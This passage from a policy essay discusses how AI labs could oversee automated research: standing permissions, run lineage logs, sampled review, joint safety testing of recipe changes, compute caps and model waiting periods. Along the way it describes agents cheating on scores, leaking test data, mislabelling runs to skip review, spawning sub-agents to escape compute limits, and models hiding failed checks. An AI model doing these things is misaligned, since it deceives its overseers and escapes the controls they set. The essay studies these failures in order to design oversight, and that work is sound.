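Misclassifying a run should also have consequences. After a violation, NIH can require prior approval for every recombinant DNA project at an institution. A developer could similarly withdraw a campaign's standing permission until someone finds out why its agents made the mistake. This would give the person in charge a strong reason to keep the descriptions accurate.

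### The return of the review queue

Broad grounds for requiring a human decision could bring back the queue that standing permission was meant to avoid. If 2% of 10,000 daily runs need a decision, and each of these harder cases takes an hour, the 200 reviews would require 25 people working eight-hour days.

The better solution is to group the runs. If those 200 runs test 15 changes and use five new datasets, people have 20 decisions to make, and three reviewers can manage that at an hour per decision. This is why several of the verdicts above apply to a change or a dataset rather than to each run. The grouping needs care, though, because an agent could add unrelated modifications to a change that a person has already approved.

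An industry that expects the grounds for review to be too broad may get them withdrawn, as happened to FDA. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), FDA tried in 2011 to update its guidance on when a changed medical device needs a new application. Manufacturers objected that the number of applications would grow exponentially, and in 2012 Congress forced the agency to withdraw the draft. The forecast came from companies that opposed the change, and Congress acted before anyone could test it. A developer's own researchers could resist in a similar way, and they would have easier access to the people who write the rules because they work in the same building.

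Biology regulators are trying to widen their rules and reduce paperwork at the same time. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) introduces a draft policy that would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines and cover biohazards generally. NIH (2026) also proposes to let one or a few committee members approve certain lower-risk classes of work on the committee's behalf, including work with well-characterised cell lines, which the current guidelines don't permit. An AI developer could divide the work in the same way, with one trained reviewer for routine decisions and a panel for runs on the strongest model. The fine-tune that removes refusals would go to the panel at least the first time.

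The NRC has proposed narrowing its grounds for requiring review. Under the July proposal, described in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. Operators with an acceptable programme for checking their methods could also change some of those methods without NRC review. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change the NRC had completed under the relevant executive order.

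AI developers can't yet narrow their grounds for requiring human approval the way the NRC did. An engineer can use the records of similar valves to estimate how much a new valve raises the risk of an accident. Nobody has comparable records for reward signals, so a claim that a new one raises the risk of deception by only 1% would be little more than a guess.

### Runs that fit no category

No list of grounds will cover everything that agents try. NIH admits that its guidelines "cannot anticipate every possible situation". By default, it puts unlisted experiments in the category that requires notice at the start, so the scientist can begin at once and the committee reviews the work later. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers who are unsure which category applies to register the experiment.

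The nuclear rule is stricter about unfamiliar risks. It requires the operator to get approval before making any change that could cause a type of accident nobody has evaluated. This makes sense for a reactor because engineers have spent decades listing what can go wrong, so a new type of accident is a serious surprise. In AI research, new situations are common, and most are harmless.

When the software can't classify a run, a sensible default would depend on the strength of the model. A run on a toy model with no sensitive data or outside access could start immediately and appear on a list for someone to read later. A run on one of the company's strongest models should wait for a person, even overnight, while the agent does other work.

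The amount of review work and delay depends on how many runs fall into this group, which nobody has measured. If 1% of 10,000 daily runs needed a human decision, two or three reviewers could handle them at ten minutes each. The share could be much higher in original research, because a new idea is less likely to fit an existing category. The default would then delay some of the most valuable experiments. Reviewers could reduce the delay by turning each decision into a rule for similar runs, with an expiry date in case the models become much stronger.

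An agent that expects to wait until morning for approval has an incentive to describe an unusual run as a familiar one. So when information is missing, the software should ask a person rather than let the agent guess. For example, if the agent can't identify the model that wrote the training data for a run on a strong model, the run should wait until someone finds out.

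## Approving research programmes, budgets and adoption instead of single runs

A person can oversee thousands of small runs without reading each proposal. They can decide whether to approve the campaign the runs belong to, how much compute research may use in total, which of the resulting changes to adopt, or whether a new model may be used to do more research. These decisions come up much less often than single runs, so people have time to think about them.

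### A campaign under standing permission

To approve a campaign, a named person signs a standing permission before the agents start. For the filter that removes near-copies of web pages, the terms might look like this:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | A filter that lowers loss on text outside the training data |
| Models | New models with up to a billion weights, starting from random weights |
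| Data | Two named collections of web pages, no customer data |
| Compute | 2,700 GPU-hours, including jobs started by other agents in the campaign |
| End date | 14 days after the start |
| Stopping conditions | An edit to the scoring code, an attempt to reach an outside network, or an efficiency gain above 20% |

Eight chips running five-minute tests for 14 days can complete about 32,000 runs under this permission. The runs would cost about $5,400 at the illustrative $2 per chip-hour, so an hour of a senior reviewer's time at $500 adds about 9% to the cost.

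The last stopping condition halts work after a large gain until a person has looked at the result. The company wants large gains, but a filter that helps this much is suspicious. The agent may have let test text into the training data, or found a way to cheat, as the nine agents at Anthropic did.

The software that assigns chips can enforce the terms on models, data, compute and dates, for example by refusing a job that loads the wrong weights, but it can't enforce the goal. An agent could spend the fortnight working on the optimiser instead of the filter, or find a filter that lowers the loss by throwing out most text in smaller languages. The second result meets every term of the permission, so someone has to notice the problem later.

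People seem to think harder about plans than about single actions, judging by rejection rates in Claude Code. That advantage disappears if the plan is too vague to reject. Permission to "improve pretraining" on any model for a year would be a formality, and so would a narrow permission that a manager renews every two weeks without asking what the agents found.

The compute limit also fails if agents can start other agents with fresh allowances. If one agent starts ten others and all eleven may use 2,700 GPU-hours each, the campaign can use 29,700. The software has to count every job against the limit of the campaign that the agent running it belongs to, which requires a record of which agent started each job and each new agent.

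### Records of each run and its lineage

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a log that covers all of a company's compute. For each research job, it would record the owner, code, datasets, chip type, time window and GPU-hours. It would also record which agent started the job and which jobs and agents the job started. For a model working inside the company, the log would list the research jobs the model launched.

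Part of the log for the filter campaign might look like this:

| Job | Started by | Code and data | GPU-hours | Jobs it started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researcher | Main agent for the campaign | 40 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | Job 1 | Filter A, web collection | 300 | None |
| 3 | Job 1 | Second agent, to make harder examples | 60 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | Job 3 | Generates dataset D | 500 | None |
| 5 | Job 3 | Filter B, dataset D | 900 | None |

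The same researcher owns all five jobs, which have used 1,800 of the 2,700 GPU-hours. Suppose someone discovers that job 4 copied test questions into dataset D. A search for D finds job 5, whose good score can no longer be trusted, and any jobs in other campaigns that used the dataset. If the log didn't record which agent started each job, jobs 3 to 5 could be mistaken for a separate campaign with its own allowance.

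A full lineage needs two fields beyond those Dean and Larsen list for research jobs. One is the checkpoint a run starts from. Without it, a short fine-tune of the company's strongest model looks much like a test on a toy model. The other is the version of the main recipe that incorporated the result, so that a person can trace a fault in a finished model back to the campaign that caused it.

Companies have begun to publish totals of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. Totals help evaluators judge the pace of research, but they would need the individual entries to find out what happened to dataset D.

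### Random checks within a campaign

Someone still has to read a sample of the runs to find problems that the terms of the permission didn't anticipate. If reviewers check a random 5% of runs, they have only a 5% chance of selecting one particular bad run. But agents tend to repeat a trick that works. If twenty related runs use it, the chance of selecting at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With sixty related runs, the chance is about 95%. Once a reviewer has found one, the lineage leads to the others.

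These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad run they read. If they recognise only half, the effective rate is 2.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of the twenty falls to 40%. Reviewers might miss a reward signal that subtly encourages dishonesty, however many examples they see.

At ten minutes per run, checking 5% of a thousand daily runs takes one person about eight hours, or a full working day. Checking the same share of 10,000 daily runs would take ten or eleven people. A company could check a smaller share of five-minute tests and use the time saved to check more of the runs that start from strong models.

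All of this happens after the runs, so it can't prevent harm during training. But it still lets a person stop the campaign or throw out its results before they enter the main recipe.

### Adoption into the main recipe

Approval of adoption covers the accumulated changes from every campaign, whether an agent or a person found them. Suppose a company has adopted 40 changes since a person last approved the recipe. Each made training about 1% more efficient and passed a safety test on its own.

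In the safety test, a model works on programming tasks in which one check fails, and testers count how often it hides the failure. Under the last approved recipe, the rate was 2%. The company sends a change to a person only if it raises the rate by more than 0.2 percentage points. Each of the 40 changes raises it by 0.1 points:

| Comparison | Rate before | Rate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
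| First change against the approved recipe | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.1 points |
| Fortieth change against the latest recipe | 5.9% | 6.0% | 0.1 points |
| All 40 together against the approved recipe | 2.0% | 6.0% | 4.0 points |

No comparison with the latest recipe goes to a person, because that recipe already contains the damage from earlier changes, but a comparison with the last approved recipe shows that the rate has tripled.

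Testing the changes together also makes the problem easier to detect. Even if testers give each model 10,000 tasks, the random error in the difference between two rates near 2% is typically about 0.2 points (√(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) ≈ 0.002), so they could easily miss a real increase of 0.1 points. In the joint test, the typical error is about 0.9 points with only 1,000 tasks per model, and an increase of 4 points stands out. Ideally, testers would also train each version more than once.

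The joint test also measures the total gain. Forty gains of 1% would compound to about 1.49 times the baseline, but overlap between them might reduce the measured figure to 1.3. The approver can then weigh the measured 30% gain against the measured increase in dishonesty.

The company could run this comparison on two mid-sized models. Using 2,000 chips for a week on each would cost about $1.3 million in total, less than 0.3% of the cost of the $480 million frontier run.

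If the approver refuses the whole set, the testers can look for the cause by splitting the set in half and testing each half. If one change is responsible, about six rounds of halving will isolate it. In this example, each half adds about 2 points, so no single change is responsible and the approver has to give up some efficiency. The search is harder if two changes cause a problem only in combination. If they fall into different halves, both halves pass, so the testers have to keep one half in the recipe and add back parts of the other.

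Whatever subset the approver accepts must be tested together before it becomes the new baseline. To enforce the decision, the company can keep the approved recipe in a protected part of its codebase and allow large runs to start only from there. It should also give engineers standing permission to make emergency repairs. They sometimes have to change a recipe during a run, for instance when the loss suddenly rises, and leaving 100,000 chips idle costs $200,000 an hour.

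A check on adoption misses improvements that never enter the main recipe. For example, an agent may write tools that make an existing model much better at research, or fine-tune an experimental model that researchers gradually start using. The joint test can also miss effects that appear only at full size.

Refusal also leaves an overhang, because the 40 changes still exist and the agents can add another 40 while the approver waits for better evidence. For this reason, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues for slowing the research itself as well as the training runs.

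### A budget for capabilities research

One way to slow the research is to approve a fixed amount of compute for it each quarter. A thousand-run sweep uses the same amount of the budget whether the company calls it one campaign or ten. As agents get faster, they reach the limit sooner, and people have to decide which experiments get the remaining compute.

Dean and Larsen illustrate such a budget with two invented allocations. In the first, 66% of a company's compute goes to capabilities work and 19% to customers. In the second, capabilities work gets 20% and customers get 51%, and safety research and systems that check for misuse also get larger shares.

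In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They use the term for a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research themselves. They say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. They also think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to put a more lasting policy in place.

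The pace of research would fall by less than the compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a cap cuts research compute by more than three-quarters, from 66% of the total to 15%, and nothing else changes, software progress slows only by about half, to (15/66)^0.45 ≈ 51% of its former rate. Research labour, which includes agents' work, would have to grow about 3.4-fold to make up the difference (3.4^0.55 ≈ 1.96). But agents also use compute, and Dean and Larsen count agents' work on capabilities towards the cap. So a company would have to make its agents more capable or more compute-efficient, rather than use more compute to run them.

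METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share drops below half after accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic had reason to give its more productive researchers. If he is right, a cap on compute restricts one of the main causes of the acceleration. However, the equation is only a model, and researchers would probably drop their least promising experiments first, which would reduce the cap's effect.

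A budget does not protect against a cheap but dangerous run. The $83 fine-tune that removes a model's refusals would fit under any practical cap, so something other than its cost has to trigger human approval.

A government could back up the total cap with a limit on the compute in any single training run. One large run is harder to hide than many small ones, so this limit would still restrain a company that understated its research compute. A tax that rises with research compute could also discourage companies from using all the compute the cap allows.

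*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a company that can take extra compute for safety research either from its customers or from capabilities research. Only the second choice delays new capabilities. In the baseline case, taking compute from customers early on reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers that probability by at most about one more percentage point.

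This is evidence against treating delay as a cap's only purpose, though it depends on how productive safety research is. In Dean and Larsen's example, about 70% of the compute taken from capabilities work goes to customers. That would slow research, but Gan's result suggests that safety research may be a better use for much of that compute.

### What counts as capabilities work

A cap on capabilities research requires a definition of that research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition such that restricting the work it covers would substantially slow AI progress, even if companies relabel or adjust their projects to avoid the restriction. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to apply the definition.

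Westover and Sheffield point out that a simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does, would meet all three. They prefer to exclude narrow safety work and narrow product development, so that a company can spend its remaining compute on making models safer and serving the public. Outside access also spreads power and information about what the models can do. They would consider dropping the exclusions if these proved too hard to judge.

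Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research because the same experiment can serve both purposes. Anthropic's nine agents worked on a safety problem, but their best method also improved training on mathematics and coding. A tool that finds faults in reinforcement-learning environments makes models less likely to cheat and also makes training more productive. Dean and Larsen would count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, so they would probably include both examples.

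Westover and Sheffield also lean towards counting too much work rather than too little, because they consider it worse to miss work that speeds up AI than to include work that doesn't. The drawback is that a safety team could lose its compute for doing something useful.

They treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This is reasonable for measuring a company's overall pace, as long as the log first adds up the compute used by related runs. It would be a mistake to ignore the campaign of 32,000 five-minute tests because each test is small enough to be exempt.

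A single company has an easier task than a regulator. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a company pausing on its own can define the pause by its existing teams and projects, and improve the definition later. A company could define a research budget the same way, but outsiders would have difficulty comparing its 15% with another company's.

### Misclassified and unrecorded compute

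A cap gives a company a reason to classify research as something else. Dean and Larsen warn that this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A team that needs chips may sincerely describe its new training method as product work. The company may also send experiments to outside suppliers, whose chips don't appear in its log.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes a similar criticism of all limits on the resources for AI development. Such limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but they seem fairly easy to game.

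Dean and Larsen, for example, propose that companies publish their compute allocation every two weeks, with an estimate of its error, and that an outside auditor verify it. Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. This makes it hard to hide a large research project under another label, because the auditor is more likely to select larger projects.

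The same method would almost never find the dangerous fine-tune. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 3.36 million GPU-hours in two weeks, and the fine-tune uses 42 of them. If it counted as a project of its own, the chance of selecting it would be about 0.04% (30 × 42 / 3,360,000). To find small dangerous runs, reviewers need to sample by run and check runs on strong models most closely.

Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to evade the rules. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, or 40% more than it reports. No one has yet tested their estimate at a real company.

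Unrecorded compute undermines the other kinds of approval too. Lifland points out that a company could start an unapproved training run, or use a restricted model, on chips that the auditors don't know about. An auditor therefore has to begin with an inventory of the chips and compare it with the log.

### Waiting before a new model does research

The remaining decision is when a new model may join the research. A stronger automated researcher can get more out of the same budget and campaigns. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Companies have done some of this for years, for instance by having a model write code to filter data. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

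Amodei, in a passage quoted by Lifland, suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified government agency could extend this period substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment, which applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that the delay could grow over time.

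The company keeps working with the previous model during the wait, so it loses only the difference between the two. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. In a 60-day wait, the old model does what the new one would have done in 50 days, so the company loses 10 days of the new model's work. If the new model would double the speed, the company loses 30 days. The wait therefore slows research more when the jumps between models are larger, which fits Amodei's description of it as "a control rod".

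Each new model starts another wait, so the losses add up over several generations. Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the total:

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) | Lifland |
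| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) | Gould and Bostock |

Both groups used the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he also generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Even so, Gould and Bostock note that the waits gain much less time than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in an earlier essay. Häggström finds 14 days almost absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits would total only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. Lifland calls the effect of 14 days "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the method, though he would like a longer period.

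If the rule covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, a company could release a series of small updates to its own researchers without triggering a wait. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026, posted as elifland and romeo) describes a version that avoids this. A company could use only models no more capable than those it had trained a set number of months earlier, so the combined effect of small updates would count. The post also discusses a freeze, which would bar the use of any model above a fixed level of ability in AI research.

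A waiting period ends on schedule whatever testers have found, so it isn't prior approval. To turn it into prior approval, a company would have to name someone to decide, at the end of the wait, whether the model may start work. Anthropic has done something similar at least once. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company limited one frontier model's internal use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

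In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton proposes a different test, under which companies may use only publicly released models for their own research. Outsiders could then see what the automated researchers can do. But a company might rush a model's release so that its researchers could use it, and a public release is much harder to reverse than an internal one.

None of these rules stops the previous model from running experiments. Its campaigns can keep adding improvements during the wait, and better tools can make it a stronger researcher than it was when the company first approved it. A company could also use a competitor's newly released model, so Lifland thinks auditors would have to check for research done with outside models.

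### Compute caps or safety conditions

Amodei sees two ways for a government to slow AI development. It could limit the compute for research, or block the training and deployment of models that lack adequate safeguards. Johnson reports that he is open to both but more "enthusiastic" about the second, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A compute limit would not give them that reason, because careful and careless companies would get the same allowance.

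According to elifland and romeo, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would rather block internal deployment than move compute away from research, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments. This puts the decision at the point where a new model would begin to speed up research.

The AI Futures Project prefers caps, largely because it doubts that anyone can judge the safety evidence well enough. A cap applies regardless of the evidence, so a persuasive but mistaken safety argument can't lift it.

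The choice between conditions and a cap depends mainly on how well people can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. If they could do this reliably, conditions would be better because they would hold back only the dangerous models. At present people can't, particularly before training, which favours the cap. But the cap's advantage is reduced because auditors also have to make difficult judgements about which experiments count as capabilities research.

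Elifland and romeo rate caps as about as good as restrictions on internal use, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The cap would slow research immediately, while the restriction would bring longer-term benefits. If only one were politically feasible, they would support that one.

Leicht also wants to combine measures, using limits on resources, safety standards and limits on the speed of progress in sequence. A company that combined them in its own approval process could set a research budget each quarter, decide which improvements to adopt before each large run, and require a separate decision before a new model joined the research. It could use the same log for all three decisions, and the approver could estimate from the unused improvements in it how large a jump the next run might bring.
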